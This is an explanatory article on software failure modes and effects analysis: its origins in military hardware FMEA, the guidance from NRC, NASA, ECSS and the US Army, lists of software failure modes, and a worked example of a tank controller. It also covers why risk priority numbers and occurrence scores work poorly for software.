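# Software failure modes and effects analysis: how to do it, what it finds, and why it fails on low-level code

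## What software failure modes and effects analysis is

Software failure modes and effects analysis (SFMEA) is a method in which engineers take each part of a program in turn, suppose it goes wrong, and work out what the whole system would do. They use it mainly on software that controls physical equipment, such as car brakes, spacecraft and the safety systems of nuclear power plants. They adapted it, with little change, from a hardware method called failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA).

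A failure mode is a way a part can go wrong, such as a valve sticking shut, a wire breaking, or a signal arriving late. Its effects are whatever follows from that. An analyst lists the failure modes of each part of the system, traces each one to its effects, and enters the result as a row in a worksheet. Designers then use the worksheet to decide which failures they must design out and which they can accept.

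### The procedure for hardware

Many later guides build on the US Department of Defense's *Procedures for Performing a Failure Mode, Effects and Criticality Analysis* (1980), which engineers usually cite by its number, MIL-STD-1629A. It lays down eight steps:

1. Define the system: what it is for, what each item does in each phase of a mission, and what counts as a failure.
2. Draw block diagrams of how the items depend on one another. These are the paths along which a failure will travel.
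3. List the failure modes of every item and every interface, with their effects.
4. Judge each mode by its worst potential consequence and give it a severity category.
5. Record how an operator would notice the failure, and what could make up for it.
6. Propose a change to the design, or some other action, that removes the failure or controls the risk.
7. Work out what else that change would affect.
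8. Write up the analysis, including the problems that no redesign could remove.

For the third step, the Department of Defense supplies a checklist. Analysts must consider whether each output could start too early, fail to start on time, be intermittent, fail to stop on time, disappear during operation or degrade. They must also add any failures specific to the system. Severity runs from category I (catastrophic), which means possible death or the loss of the aircraft or ship, to category IV (minor), which means an unplanned repair.

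A relay makes a convenient example. It is a switch that works by electricity: a small current through a coil pulls two contacts together, and a larger current can then flow through the contacts. Suppose that a relay starts the pump that cools an engine. With the columns of the military worksheet, one row for that relay might look like this, turned on its side to fit the page:

| Worksheet column | Entry for the relay |
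|---|---|
| Identification number | 3.2.1 |
| Item | Pump relay |
| Function | Connects power to the cooling pump on command |
| Failure mode and causes | Contacts stay open on command; broken coil or burnt contacts |
| Mission phase | Engine running at full load |
| Failure effects: local | No current reaches the pump motor |
| Failure effects: next higher level | Coolant stops circulating |
| Failure effects: end | Engine overheats and suffers major damage |
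| Detection method | High-temperature alarm |
| Compensating provisions | Operator starts a standby pump by hand |
| Severity | II, critical |
| Remarks | Consider starting the standby pump automatically |

The opposite failure, in which the contacts weld together and will not open, has its own row. The pump then runs when it is not needed, and the severity drops to IV.

A failure mode can have three kinds of effect: the local effect is on the item itself, the next-level effect is on the assembly that contains it, and the end effect, or system effect, is on the whole system. An effect at one level becomes a failure mode at the level above, so someone analysing the engine can start from "coolant stops circulating" without knowing that the system contains a relay. This lets several teams divide a large analysis.

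Each row assumes that only one thing has failed. When analysts trace the relay's failure, they assume that everything else works, so the alarm sounds and the standby pump starts. This keeps the work manageable. A hundred parts with three failure modes each make 300 rows, whereas every pairing of failures in two different parts would make 44,550. But the assumption can also hide serious problems, and the Department of Defense makes exceptions for the worst cases. If a failure would be undetectable, the analyst must also consider the effect of a second failure. A dead temperature alarm, for example, has no effect until the relay sticks. For a backup or safety device, the analyst must also assume the emergency that called for it. Single failures are still the core of current practice. *Guideline for Failure Modes and Effects Analysis and Risk Assessment* (Lindsey, 2024), a handbook for NASA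 missions, gives the goal as determining how any single failure can affect a system.

The word "criticality" in the military title refers to a second stage, in which analysts who have failure rates to hand rank the failure modes by number. For each mode they calculate

C = β × α × λ × t

Here λ is the rate at which the part fails, t is its operating time, α is the fraction of its failures that take this form, and β is the probability that such a failure leads to the loss described by the severity category. Suppose the relay fails twice in a million hours, 60 per cent of its failures leave the contacts open, half of those ruin the engine, and the mission lasts 1,000 hours. Then C is 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.000002 × 1,000, or 0.0006. The calculation needs failure rates, which the Department of Defense publishes for electronic parts in a separate handbook. It also needs a full list of each part's failure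 modes, because otherwise the values of α for that part won't add up to one.

### What changes when the part is software

The Department of Defense states on the first page of its procedure, "This standard does not apply to software." NASA still bases its SFMEA guidance on that procedure and tells engineers to follow the steps with software components in place of hardware ones.

The substitution works smoothly as long as the components are large. In *A Study on Hazard Analysis in High Integrity Software Standards and Guidelines*, written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, Ippolito and Wallace (1995) considered a railway crossing whose program must turn on warning lights as a train approaches and keep them on until it has passed. They listed four failure modes: the lights do not come on, come on with no train near, go off too soon, or come on too late. All four fit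 the military checklist easily. An analyst could fill in the effects columns without knowing how the program works, because a driver who sees no lights is in the same danger whether the fault is in a bulb or a line of code.

The column for causes is harder to fill in. Ippolito and Wallace point out that hardware often fails at random, through age or poor workmanship, while software fails only because of design faults. A relay that worked yesterday can fail today because its contacts have burnt a little further, whereas software, in NASA's words, "is either functional or already broken (but no one knows it)".

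This is why software analysis needs the distinction between a fault and a failure, which hardware engineers can often blur. A fault is a defect already present in the code or design, and a failure is the event in which the system stops doing what it should. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors, explains in *Identification and Analysis of Failure Modes in Digital Instrumentation and Controls* that logic does not degrade as a component does, but a system can fail when some combination of inputs and internal conditions triggers an existing fault. Suppose the crossing program loses count if a second train enters the section before the first has left. On a quiet line, the fault may go unnoticed for twenty years. The program will fail the first time two trains run that close together, and again every time they do.

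Because of this distinction, NRC staff prefer the term "fault mode" for software. Most of the literature still uses "failure mode", and an analyst fills in the same column either way.

Several assumptions that hardware analysts rely on do not hold for software. One is that a spare part protects against failure. A second relay protects the engine because it wears at its own pace, but a second computer running the same program on the same inputs contains the same fault and will fail at the same moment. Engineers call this a common cause failure, in which one cause makes several supposedly independent parts fail together. An entry such as "backup computer takes over" in the compensating provisions column may therefore describe a backup that gives no protection.

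Software also has no obvious value for the failure rate, λ, in the criticality formula. How often a software fault does harm depends on how often its triggering conditions occur, which varies between installations. The NRC's staff concluded that even good records of past failures would be little help in predicting how likely a complex safety system is to fail, because systems and their surroundings differ so much. SFMEA is therefore mostly qualitative, and it relies more on severity ratings than on estimates of likelihood.

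Failure modes are also easier to list for hardware than for software, because analysts can look them up. *Recommended Failure Modes and Effects Analysis (FMEA) Practices for Non-Automobile Applications* (2001), published by SAE (formerly the Society of Automotive Engineers), sorts parts into types such as relays, resistors, pumps and valves according to how they typically fail, and analysts take the modes from the type. A relay has only a few, confirmed by decades of relay failures. A program is usually new and written for one purpose, and its possible failures are as varied as the mistakes programmers can make.

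The NRC looked for a complete list of failure modes for digital systems. Its staff interviewed specialists in safety-critical systems, held a two-day meeting with them, and reviewed more than 150 documents. They found eleven different sets of failure modes and no agreement that any was complete. Some experts thought it unlikely that anyone could produce a complete set for even a moderately complex system. Michael Holloway of NASA's Langley Research Center said that for such a system, "you can never be sure that you've got a comprehensive set". This is serious for a regulator because a mode missing from the list is a dangerous condition that nobody has examined.

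Software failure modes are also harder to identify after a failure. An engineer can open a relay and see that its contacts have welded. NRC staff note that a late or wrong output leaves no such physical trace, so investigators need extra information, such as a history of the program's run, to establish what happened. Engineers therefore accumulate experience of software failures slowly, and that experience fills fewer of the gaps in the list of failure modes.

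### Forward and backward search

The gaps matter even more because FMEA works forward from cause to effect. The analyst supposes that a component has gone wrong and asks what happens next. In fault tree analysis, the analyst instead starts with an unwanted event, such as a train colliding with a car on the crossing, and works backward to its possible causes.

A backward search can only find the causes of accidents that somebody has already thought of. A forward search such as FMEA needs no list of accidents, so it can find hazards that nobody foresaw, which Ippolito and Wallace count among its strengths. But it can only start from failure modes that somebody has written down. Analysts also spend a good deal of effort on failures that turn out to be harmless, because, as NASA observes, the error-handling code in a well-defended design already deals with many of them.

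Engineers often use "bottom-up" to mean forward, which is a little misleading. The Department of Defense allows an analyst to start with the smallest parts and work up, or to start with the system's major functions and work down. In both cases, the analyst reasons from a failure to its consequences on each row. Where the analyst starts matters a great deal for software, because the major functions are documented long before the code is written.

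### Origins

According to SAE, engineers had always considered what would happen if a component failed, but formal methods appeared only in the early 1960s, when the aerospace industry began to need them. SAE published a procedure in 1967. The first version of the military standard, for ships, followed in 1974, and by the 1980s FMEA was a normal part of aerospace design. Ford issued a manual for cars and car factories in 1988. The Pentagon withdrew the military standard, *Procedures for Performing a Failure Mode, Effects and Criticality Analysis*, in 1998, after a policy change in favour of commercial standards. SAE wrote its 2001 practice as the successor and extended the scope to software. Lindsey still lists the military standard among the applicable documents in 2024.

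Donald Reifer, a software consultant, proposed applying failure modes and effects analysis to software in a three-page "concept paper", *Software Failure Modes and Effects Analysis* (Reifer, 1979), a year before the Department of Defense excluded software from its own procedure. He wanted to find hazards in the requirements and design, before any code existed, so that programmers could build in defences such as self-checking routines. The analysis he proposed was high-level, and the paper included no trial on a real system.

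Peter Goddard, an engineer at Hughes Aircraft and later at Raytheon, applied the method in more detail. *Validating the safety of embedded real-time control systems using FMEA* (Goddard, 1993) applied it to the small computers that control parts of a car, and included corrupted data, a kind of failure that a list of functions does not show. Goddard reported that being able to trace the effects of bad data had proved crucial in telling design teams where the risks lay. *Software FMEA techniques* (Goddard, 2000) described further analyses of brakes, throttle and steering, at both the system level and a detailed level. Goddard, who developed the technique, called the results "promising" but added that instructions for applying it during design were still largely missing from the literature.

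Reifer's and Goddard's methods share a name but are rather different. The first treats a program as a set of functions and asks what happens if one of them does not do its job. The second follows individual pieces of data through the program. NASA expects the greatest benefit from analyzing requirements and design, when changes are still cheap, though analysts must then partly guess what the lower-level components will be. By the time the code exists and an analyst can trace actual variables, it is often too late to change the requirements. The analyst must also deal with variables that depend on one another, effects that depend on timing, and software from other companies whose source may be closed. Engineers who use the method disagree about whether its usefulness at a high level carries over to code.

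## Choosing the level of detail and the failure modes

Before starting the worksheet, an analyst must decide what counts as a part and which failures to consider for each part, and write down what the analysis will leave out. Practice varies on all of these choices. Haapanen and Helminen (2002) noted in *Failure mode and effects analysis of software-based automation systems* that the popularity of FMEA had led to "multiple interpretations, practices and standards". Some years later, NRC staff reviewed the literature on software FMEA and found six distinct methods and no standard procedure.

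### Two levels or three

Goddard's two levels of analysis, system and detailed, suit different stages of a project. According to the NRC's summary of his method, system-level analysis can begin once designers have settled the architecture and assigned each function to a piece of software. The code isn't written yet, so the analyst treats each piece as a black box and updates the worksheet as the design develops. Detailed analysis comes late in the design, because it needs the requirements, the top-level and detailed design descriptions, and at least pseudocode. The analyst assumes a failure in every variable and every algorithm and traces the effects of each failure to the output signals.

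Bowles and Wan built on this work in a paper on a small control system, a device that keeps a ball floating at a set height in a tube. The NRC's staff report that they used three levels:

- **Functional analysis** asks what happens if one of the program's functions goes wrong. Bowles and Wan divided their program into four.
- **Interface analysis** looks at what passes between software modules, or between software and hardware. They found three such interfaces.
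- **Detailed analysis** follows the effect of a single wrong variable on the output.

Functional analysis is roughly the same as Goddard's system level, so the addition is the interface level. Interfaces need separate analysis because two modules can each do their own job and still interpret the data passed between them differently. The U.S. Army's *Reliable Software Statement of Work Language Guidance* (2022), written for engineers who draw up contracts for weapon systems, gives the example of the Mars Climate Orbiter, a spacecraft lost because of a conflict between metric and English units. To catch a mismatch like that, an analyst needs to know the type, size, format, scale and units of the data that cross each boundary. An interface specification provides these long before there is any pseudocode.

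The U.S. Army also splits the functional level into three layers. The top layer covers general requirements of the whole system, such as running for a long time without degrading. The Patriot air-defence system failed to meet that requirement, and the Army points out that such problems usually can't be traced to any one feature. The middle layer covers requirements on a single capability, such as coping with peak load. At the lowest layer, analysts check whether each written requirement could itself be wrong. For example, NASA's DART spacecraft had a requirement for velocity accuracy of plus or minus two metres per second, which was the wrong figure.

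### How far down to go

Engineers disagree about whether analysis at the detailed level is worth the effort. The U.S. Army calls it expensive and "not recommended", and objects that the SAE practice implies analysts should go through source code line by line. The Army argues that most software failures involve several lines or even several functions, so line-by-line analysis covers less for the same effort. Analysts also can't find a fault in code that was never written. For example, the programmers of Denver airport's luggage system assumed that every bag would sit perfectly on the belt, and wrote no code to handle one that did not.

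The Army adds that more than half of all software faults originate in the specification or design, citing the software reliability specialist Ann Marie Neufelder. That is a good reason to start with the specification, but a large minority of faults arise later. Nathaniel Ozarin, whose papers the NRC's staff reviewed, favours analysing the code because the higher the level of analysis, the more it depends on what the designers intended rather than on what the product does.

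In 2010, Goddard himself told NRC staff that detailed analysis was "becoming moot" because it takes so much labour. He thought it might not be worth the effort where the hardware already gives adequate protection. Bowles and Wan similarly recommended detailed analysis mainly for systems without effective hardware protection for their memory and results. A small, cheap controller without that protection is therefore a better candidate than a large computer with it.

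For European space projects, the level of detail depends on the purpose of the analysis. *Software dependability and safety* (2017), a handbook from ECSS, the body that sets standards for those projects, describes two levels. Engineers work from the specification or the architecture to find out which components are critical, and from the detailed design to make a component they already know is critical safer. The 2017 revision dropped an earlier discussion of using SFMEA on source code, but it still allows analysts to go that far "if necessary".

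ECSS also has a useful rule for criticality studies, which is to stop dividing the software at the smallest part that could sensibly have its own criticality rating. For example, if a satellite's logging routine can overwrite the memory of its thruster control, rating the logger as harmless achieves nothing. The analyst should either give both the higher rating or ask the designers to separate them.

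Thieme, Mosleh and colleagues, in *Incorporating software failure in risk analysis*, advise against analyzing software at the level of code, because even a medium-sized project has tens of thousands of lines. They divide a program into functions according to what it should do, ignoring how the code does it. For each function they fill in a datasheet with its purpose, its trigger, its error checks, and the type, range and rate of each input and output. Many failure modes follow directly from the datasheet, since any value with an allowed range can fall outside that range. They tried this on a program of about 1,000 lines that helps an operator keep an underwater robot clear of obstacles. The first level of division produced only five functions, including "obtain data" and "determine suggested action".

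An analyst doesn't have to examine every subsystem in the same detail. NASA tells engineers that some subsystems need no further breakdown, and that if in doubt they should ask the people who know the subsystem best.

### Ground rules and assumptions

The next job is to write down the ground rules: what counts as a failure, which kinds of failure the analysis covers, and how many failures at once are worth considering. In NASA's view there are no right or wrong ground rules, as long as the team agrees on them before it starts. Its samples, which seem to come from a combustion experiment, include these:

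- Analyse failures caused by defective code down to the level of functions and objects during detailed design.
- Leave out failures caused by human error.
- Rate each hardware failure by its worst potential effect.
- Enter identical items only once if they do the same job in the same environment and their failures have the same effects.
- Where the hazard is catastrophic, treat two component failures together as credible, but not three. Where it is only critical, treat one as credible, but not two.
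- Leave out tubing, mounting brackets and electrical wiring.

Each of these rules can add or remove many rows. The rule on human error, for example, excludes an operator sending the right command at the wrong time, which NASA lists as a failure mode elsewhere in the same handbook. The rule on catastrophic hazards relaxes the single-failure assumption where that assumption is most dangerous. The rule on identical items saves work, but a single row for two computers that run the same program should cover what happens when both fail together.

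Assumptions are different because they can turn out to be false. An analyst may not know how fast data will arrive at a port, for example. NASA advises analysts to guess if necessary, write the guess down and show it to people from other specialities, who will correct it, "sometimes loudly". In one of NASA's examples, a program reads data from 40 sources in turn. During maintenance only 20 of them are active, so each one's turn comes round twice as often, and new data may overwrite old data before the program has processed it. If an analyst had written down "data arrive at the normal rate", a colleague from maintenance could have objected.

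### Lists of failure modes

After settling the parts and rules, the analyst needs a list of ways each part could fail. Many companies start with only two or three. The NRC's staff give a typical set: the function does not happen when required, happens when not required, or happens incorrectly. ECSS also sets a minimum of three, but with a separate entry for wrong timing instead of one for unwanted action: the software does not perform the function, performs it incorrectly, or performs it at the wrong time.

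NRC staff considered two or three modes too few for a reactor's safety system, so they built a longer list from the eleven published sets they had found. They started with four modes from the French nuclear safety institute IRSN: a software module acts at the wrong time, gives a wrong value, does something unwanted, or interferes with another module. They checked the entries in the other ten sets against these four. Most matched, but some, such as erratic and intermittent output, did not. The result was a list of nine modes. The right-hand column of the table below applies them to an imaginary program that sets the speed of an engine's cooling pump.

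| Failure mode | What it covers | Example: cooling pump |
|---|---|---|
| 1. No output upon demand | No response, or no change in output, for any input | The engine heats up and the pump stays off |
| 2. Output without demand | An unwanted response | The pump starts while the engine is cold |
| 3. Output value incorrect | Too high, too low, or stuck at the previous value | The pump runs at a quarter of the speed needed |
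| 4. Output at incorrect time | Too early or too late | The pump speeds up after the engine has overheated |
| 5. Output duration too short or too long | Applies only to continuous functions | After shutdown, the pump runs for ten seconds instead of two minutes |
| 6. Output intermittent | Works correctly only some of the time | Some speed commands reach the pump and others do not |
| 7. Output flutters | Rapid, unwanted oscillation, which could damage equipment | The commanded speed swings up and down several times a second |
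| 8. Interference | Effects on another system, often through unintended connections | The pump program takes so much processor time that the fuel program runs late |
| 9. Byzantine behaviour | Arbitrary behaviour in a system spread over several computers, which could affect its backups | The program reports one speed to the main computer and another to the backup |

Some of the nine modes overlap. For example, a fluttering output is a wrong value at any given moment. The NRC's staff kept modes 5 to 8 separate because their consequences or recovery methods could differ from those of the first four. Not every mode applies to every system. Mode 5, for example, doesn't apply to a program that only switches things on and off.

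These modes describe what comes out of a system, so they suit functional analysis. Lutz and Woodhouse, who analysed the requirements for software on two spacecraft systems, needed a list for what happens inside. They separated data, which the software reads or receives, from events, which are single actions such as performing a calculation or telling an antenna to turn. Each has four fault types, which the NRC's staff illustrate with examples like these:

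| | Fault type | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Absent | A lost message; a sensor that sends nothing; a missing update |
| Data | Incorrect | A flag that misdescribes the state of the spacecraft; a wrong limit or parameter |
| Data | Wrong timing | Data too late or too early to use; a decision based on obsolete data |
| Data | Duplicate | Redundant copies; data overflow |
| Event | Halt or abnormal termination | The process hangs or deadlocks at this point |
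| Event | Omission | The event does not occur, but the process carries on |
| Event | Incorrect logic or event | A reversed branch; a wrong assumption about the current state |
| Event | Wrong timing or order | An event before the one that should precede it; a single event that repeats |

Lutz and Woodhouse used one worksheet for data and another for events, each with four columns for the item, the fault type, a description and the effect. NASA now offers engineers a nearly identical pair of forms, and adds that the analyst should also consider correct events that occur when nobody planned for them.

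In detailed analysis, a variable's failure modes depend on its type. The NRC's staff cite a scheme that Czerny and colleagues devised for car control systems. A measured quantity can be too high or too low, a true-or-false variable can have the opposite value, and a variable with a fixed set of values can hold any of the wrong ones. A gear selector with the settings park, reverse and drive has six failure modes, because each setting could appear in place of either of the other two. A selector with n settings has n × (n − 1) modes, so one with eight settings has 56. This growth is one reason detailed analysis takes so long.

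### Why no list is complete

Lutz and Woodhouse wrote that nobody can assemble a complete list of software failure modes. Even a list made for a narrow purpose can miss something. The expert committee that advises the NRC on reactor safety offered a starting list of six for a task running on a processor: it crashes, hangs, responds late, responds early, responds incorrectly or does not respond. The NRC's staff soon noticed that the list left out the case where a task waits indefinitely for something that another task holds. The program then makes no progress, although nothing in it has "failed".

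Making the list of failure modes longer helps only up to a point. The Common Weakness Enumeration, a public dictionary for security specialists, had 886 entries in November 2011, all marked as draft or incomplete. NRC staff searched it for faults that might matter in a reactor and compared the task to looking for a needle in a haystack. They had merged the system failures they found into one list, but they did not try to do the same for software faults because they had found so many in the rest of the literature.

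Specialists also disagree about what a failure mode is. Thieme and colleagues compared eight taxonomies published between 2002 and 2014, which had between 11 and 37 modes each. They excluded deadlock and memory failure as causes, and crashes as effects on the program as a whole, leaving 29 modes of software functions. Yet the advisory committee's list includes crashes as a failure mode, and Lutz and Woodhouse give deadlock as an example of one. Both classifications can be right, because whether something is a cause, a mode or an effect depends on the level of analysis. An analyst who borrows a list without checking its level may therefore mix all three in one column. Thieme and colleagues' list is tidier than the earlier ones, but it comes mostly from published modes and so has many of the same gaps.

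The U.S. Army starts from past failures instead. Its catalogue of common defects fills about a hundred pages, and contractors choose the entries that suit their system and must justify their choice. When time is short, the Army suggests checking only the defects that have harmed similar weapons, or trying one or two failure modes, such as poor error handling, on many functions. The Army says the same mistakes have recurred since 1962. Starting from past failures is a sensible way to avoid repeating them, but it helps less with a system that does something new.

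A list of component failures cannot cover every danger. The NRC's staff warn that interactions between the parts of a digital system can make it behave in unintended ways even when no part has failed.

### Hecht's objection

Two analysts who agree on a list of failure modes may still produce different worksheets, because they may apply the list to different parts of the program. Herbert Hecht, a reliability engineer, and two colleagues identified two basic ways to divide a program for FMEA, by function or by output variable, and found fault with both. According to the NRC staff's summary, they objected to dividing by function because it is subjective, so different analysts can list different functions for the same program.

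The program for the railway crossing described earlier can lose count when two trains are close together. One analyst might list two functions for it, detecting trains and controlling the lights. Another might add a third, counting the trains in the section. The second analyst will ask what happens if the count is wrong and may well discover the danger. The first will discover it only by thinking of a miscount as a cause of the lights going off too soon. Both lists are reasonable, and the method has no rule for choosing between them.

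Dividing by output variable is more repeatable, because the design fixes the variables. But Hecht and his colleagues pointed out that an analyst who considers one variable at a time will miss a programming error that affects several at once. They instead used the divisions that programmers had already made. In object-oriented software, programmers group data with the procedures that act on it, called methods. Hecht's group treated each method as a part, so two analysts would start from the same list. This works only once such a design exists, so it can't be used for the earliest analysis. At that stage, the best protection is to have several people review the list of functions before anyone fills in a row.

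### Matching the level to the project

The documents available at each stage limit the choice of level. The table below draws on advice from Goddard, NASA, ECSS and the U.S. Army. The Army wants the analysis finished before the code is finished, so it would not include the last row.

| Project stage | Documents available | Suitable level of analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements | Requirements specification | Functional, with broad functions as the parts |
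| Architectural design | The above, plus the architecture and interface specifications | Functional, for each software element; interface |
| Detailed design | The above, plus detailed design descriptions and pseudocode | Detailed, for critical components; updates to the earlier worksheets |
| Coding | The above, plus source code | Detailed, for the most critical code only; checks on earlier assumptions |

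## Carrying out a functional analysis, and what it finds

In a functional analysis, the analyst treats each function as a closed box. A small example shows how the rows lead to changes in the requirements.

### A constructed example: the tank controller

The controller described here is invented. It keeps the liquid in a factory tank between two levels. A pump fills the tank through an inlet valve, and the factory draws liquid off at the bottom. The liquid is corrosive, so an overflow could kill someone, whereas an empty tank only stops production. While the pump runs, the level rises by ten percentage points a minute. The software has four functions, with one requirement for each:

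- **Measure the level.** Read the level sensor every 100 milliseconds, average ten readings, and store the result in a variable called `level`.
- **Control the pump.** Start the pump when `level` is below 40 per cent and stop it when `level` is above 60 per cent.
- **Close the inlet valve.** Close the valve when `level` is above 90 per cent.
- **Signal the watchdog.** Send a signal to the watchdog timer every 500 milliseconds. The watchdog is a separate device that restarts the processor if the signal stops.

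The analyst takes the failure modes from the NRC's list of nine and the severity categories from the military standard, which run from I (catastrophic) to IV (minor). The local effect is on the function's own output, the next-level effect is on the pump and valve, and the system effect is on the tank and the factory. As before, each row assumes a single failure, and rows for protective functions also assume the emergency they protect against.

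Four functions with nine modes each would give up to 36 rows. These are six of them, without the columns for causes and detection:

| Function and failure mode | Local effect | Next-level effect | System effect | Severity | Change to the requirements |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Measure the level: value stuck at 50% | `level` no longer follows the liquid | A running pump never stops, and the valve stays open | Tank overflows | I | Give the valve function its own sensor |
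| 2. Control the pump: no stop command above 60% | Stop command missing | Valve closes above 90%, and the pump pushes against it | Pump suffers damage; production stops | III | Cut the pump's power when the valve closes; keep the valve closed until an operator resets it |
| 3. Control the pump: no start command below 40% | Start command missing | Pump stays off | Tank runs dry; production stops | III | Sound an alarm below 30% |
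| 4. Close the inlet valve: no close command above 90% | Close command missing | Valve stays open while a faulty pump keeps running | Tank overflows | I | Close the valve once a week as a test, with a switch to confirm that it has moved |
| 5. Signal the watchdog: signal continues after another function has halted | Watchdog does not trip | Pump and valve stay as they were | Tank overflows | I | Send the signal only when the other three functions have all finished a cycle |
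| 6. Signal the watchdog: no signal from a healthy program | Watchdog restarts the processor | Pump cuts out until the level falls below 40% | Pump starts more often than it should | IV | Stop the pump at every restart, and leave a closed valve closed |

The first row is the most valuable. The analyst supposes that `level` has stuck at 50 per cent while the pump is running, and looks for everything that uses the variable. The pump function stops the pump only above 60 per cent, so the pump keeps running. The valve function is meant to catch this situation, but it uses the same variable and leaves the valve open. The watchdog does not act because the program is still running and sending its signal, so the tank overflows in five minutes.

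A single bad value disables both functions, so this is a common cause failure, even though the valve function looks like a second line of defence on a block diagram. Giving the valve function its own sensor removes the problem, and at this stage the change adds one line to the requirements and one part to the drawing.

Under ECSS, analysts should also record the observable symptoms of each failure, and make a recommendation if there are none. Here the control-room display would show the operator 50 per cent, the middle of the normal range, until the liquid overflowed. The analyst could therefore propose a further requirement that an alarm sound if the pump has run for a minute and `level` has not changed.

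The second row shows two gaps. The first is that nobody had thought about the pump and the valve together, because each had its own requirement. When the pump fails to stop, the valve closes above 90 per cent as it should, but the pump keeps running with nowhere to send the liquid. NASA gives a similar example from a tall building's ventilation system, where the fans can wreck the dampers, the flaps that let air in and out, if the fans start before the dampers have opened. The second gap is that the requirements contain no rule for reopening the valve. If it reopened as soon as the level fell back to 90 per cent, it would open and close repeatedly until somebody noticed the pump.

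Under the single-failure assumption, the analyst would have missed the danger in the fourth row. If only the valve function has failed, the pump still stops at 60 per cent, the level never reaches 90, and the failure has no effect, so the analyst would rate it IV. When the analysis includes the emergency, the same failure lets the tank overflow one minute after the level passes 90 per cent. The valve might not move for years in normal operation, so the sensible change is to test it regularly.

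The fifth row concerns a watchdog that cannot detect when the measuring function has halted. If a timer in the processor sends the signal by itself, the signal continues after the halt, and the watchdog confirms only that the timer is working. The new requirement makes the signal depend on the work that the watchdog is supposed to protect.

The last row is the least serious, but it shows why analysts have to check each change against the others. After a restart at 50 per cent, neither pump rule applies, and the program has lost its record of whether the pump was running. The analyst assumes the pump cuts out and writes the assumption down. A restart that returned every output to its normal position would also undo a change from the second row, by opening a valve that an operator may be relying on to stay closed. The requirement for restarts therefore has to cover the valve as well as the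 pump.

ECSS would split some of these rows further, because it asks for separate analyses of transient and permanent errors where the remedies differ. Transient errors do not come back when the software restarts. An overloaded processor might freeze `level` once, and a restart would clear it. But a restart will not help if a fault such as a division by zero halts the averaging every time a certain reading arrives. ECSS also asks for each recommendation for critical software to have its own identifier, so that somebody can later check that the designers acted on it, for example by adding the second sensor.

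### The risk priority number

A real analysis produces far more than six rows, and a team has to decide which to deal with first. Many industries have used the risk priority number for this. The team gives each failure mode three scores from 1 to 10 and multiplies them:

risk priority number = severity × occurrence × detection

A severity of 10 is the worst outcome, and an occurrence of 10 is the most frequent failure. Despite the scale's name, a detection score of 10 means the team is least likely to catch the problem in time. A high product of the three scores is supposed to mean a high priority.

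Suppose that the team scores two rows of the tank worksheet like this:

| Failure | Severity | Occurrence | Detection | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `level` sticks and the tank overflows | 10 | 2 | 3 | 60 |
| Needless restart and an extra pump start | 3 | 5 | 5 | 75 |

The restarts, which are a nuisance, rank above the overflow, which is catastrophic. This happens because the scores are multiplied, so modest scores on two scales can outweigh the worst possible score on the third. A team that worked down the list would deal with the restarts first, and a team that acted only on scores above 70 would not address the overflow.

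The scores are also only rankings, which makes multiplying them questionable. A severity of 10 is worse than a severity of 5, but not twice as bad in any measurable sense. Very different failures can have the same product. For example, 24 combinations of scores give 60, and their severities range from 1 to 10. A small change in one score can also reorder the list. If somebody persuades the team to raise the stuck value's occurrence score from 2 to 3, its product rises to 90 and it moves to the top.

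In 2019, American and German car companies replaced the product of the three scores in their joint FMEA handbook with a lookup table that gives most weight to severity. The table still needs an occurrence score, which is the hardest of the three to justify for software.

### Why software has no sound occurrence score

An occurrence score needs the same kind of data as the failure rate in the military criticality formula, and software lacks those data. When the analyst fills in the tank worksheet, nobody has written the averaging code yet, so the score is a guess about whether a programmer will make a certain mistake and how often the plant will then trigger it. Waiting for the code does not help much, because the team will normally correct any fault it knows about and cannot score a fault it hasn't found.

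Records from earlier systems do not fill the gap either. According to the NRC, operating data for digital systems are too sparse and scattered to be statistically meaningful.

Analysts can also calculate a failure rate with a software reliability model, a formula that predicts future failures from data such as test results. ECSS advises against using these models to show that software meets a reliability target. The models depend on many assumptions that have not proved justified for the great majority of custom-written software, including most spacecraft software.

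Some organisations keep a likelihood column anyway but use words instead of numbers. NASA, for example, lets analysts choose between probable, occasional, remote and improbable. For software, a rating of "remote" is based on no more data than a score of 2, but it avoids false precision, and an experienced engineer may well have good reasons to think one failure more likely than another.

### Rating by severity alone

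ECSS rates software failures only by their severity, on a scale from 1 (the worst) to 4, whereas its criticality rating for hardware combines severity with probability.

Even severity can be difficult for the people who write the software, because they may not know what it will control. The company that programs the tank controller might not know whether the tank will hold acid or rainwater. ECSS therefore expects the customer to supply a list of the critical system failures that the software could cause, and gives the supplier a rule for each of three situations:

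- If the effects stay inside the software product and do not affect the system, the failure mode can have severity 4.
- If the effects reach the outside and match a failure on the customer's list, the failure mode takes its severity from that list.
- If the effects reach the outside but match nothing on the list, the supplier writes "Propagates through interfaces" and sends the row back to the customer.

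The last of these can reveal a danger that the customer missed. For example, the customer's list might contain "tank overflows" but not "pump runs against a closed valve". The supplier cannot say how much the second failure matters, but including the row ensures that somebody who knows the pump will consider it.

Each component then takes the category of its most severe failure mode. This category determines how much work the component requires, although it is based on severity and does not estimate risk. For the two highest categories, ECSS standards require independent verification and tests that cover every statement and decision in the code.

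Its weakness is that it produces many ties. In the tank worksheet, three of the four functions have a row in category I. The pump function has only category III, but it shares a processor with the others and could overwrite `level`, so it needs the same treatment. All four functions are now critical, and the team still doesn't know which to start with.

If most components come out as critical because nothing separates them, ECSS treats that as information about the design. The analyst can then recommend a change to the system, such as one processor board for the critical software and another for the rest. In the tank controller, moving the valve function to its own processor would protect it from faults in the other three functions. It also makes sense to order rows of equal severity by how many independent defences remain after the failure. The stuck value comes first because it leaves none.

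### What the German car industry recommends

In November 2025, the German car industry's association, VDA, took up the same problems in *Technical risk analysis of software-based functionalities*, a non-binding recommendation to its members. VDA writes that even the latest version of FMEA has methodological limitations for evaluating risks from software. It adds that companies often find existing risk analyses too slow, too laborious and not effective enough, for instance because the analysts have overlooked an operating condition or an interface.

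VDA tells engineers to apply software FMEA to functions and logic, not to individual lines of code. It wants them to look for weaknesses such as faulty state changes, incomplete requirements, incomplete interface definitions and poor error handling. The tank worksheet contains examples of most of these: there was no rule for reopening the valve, no defined state after a restart, and no response to a sensor value that had stopped changing.

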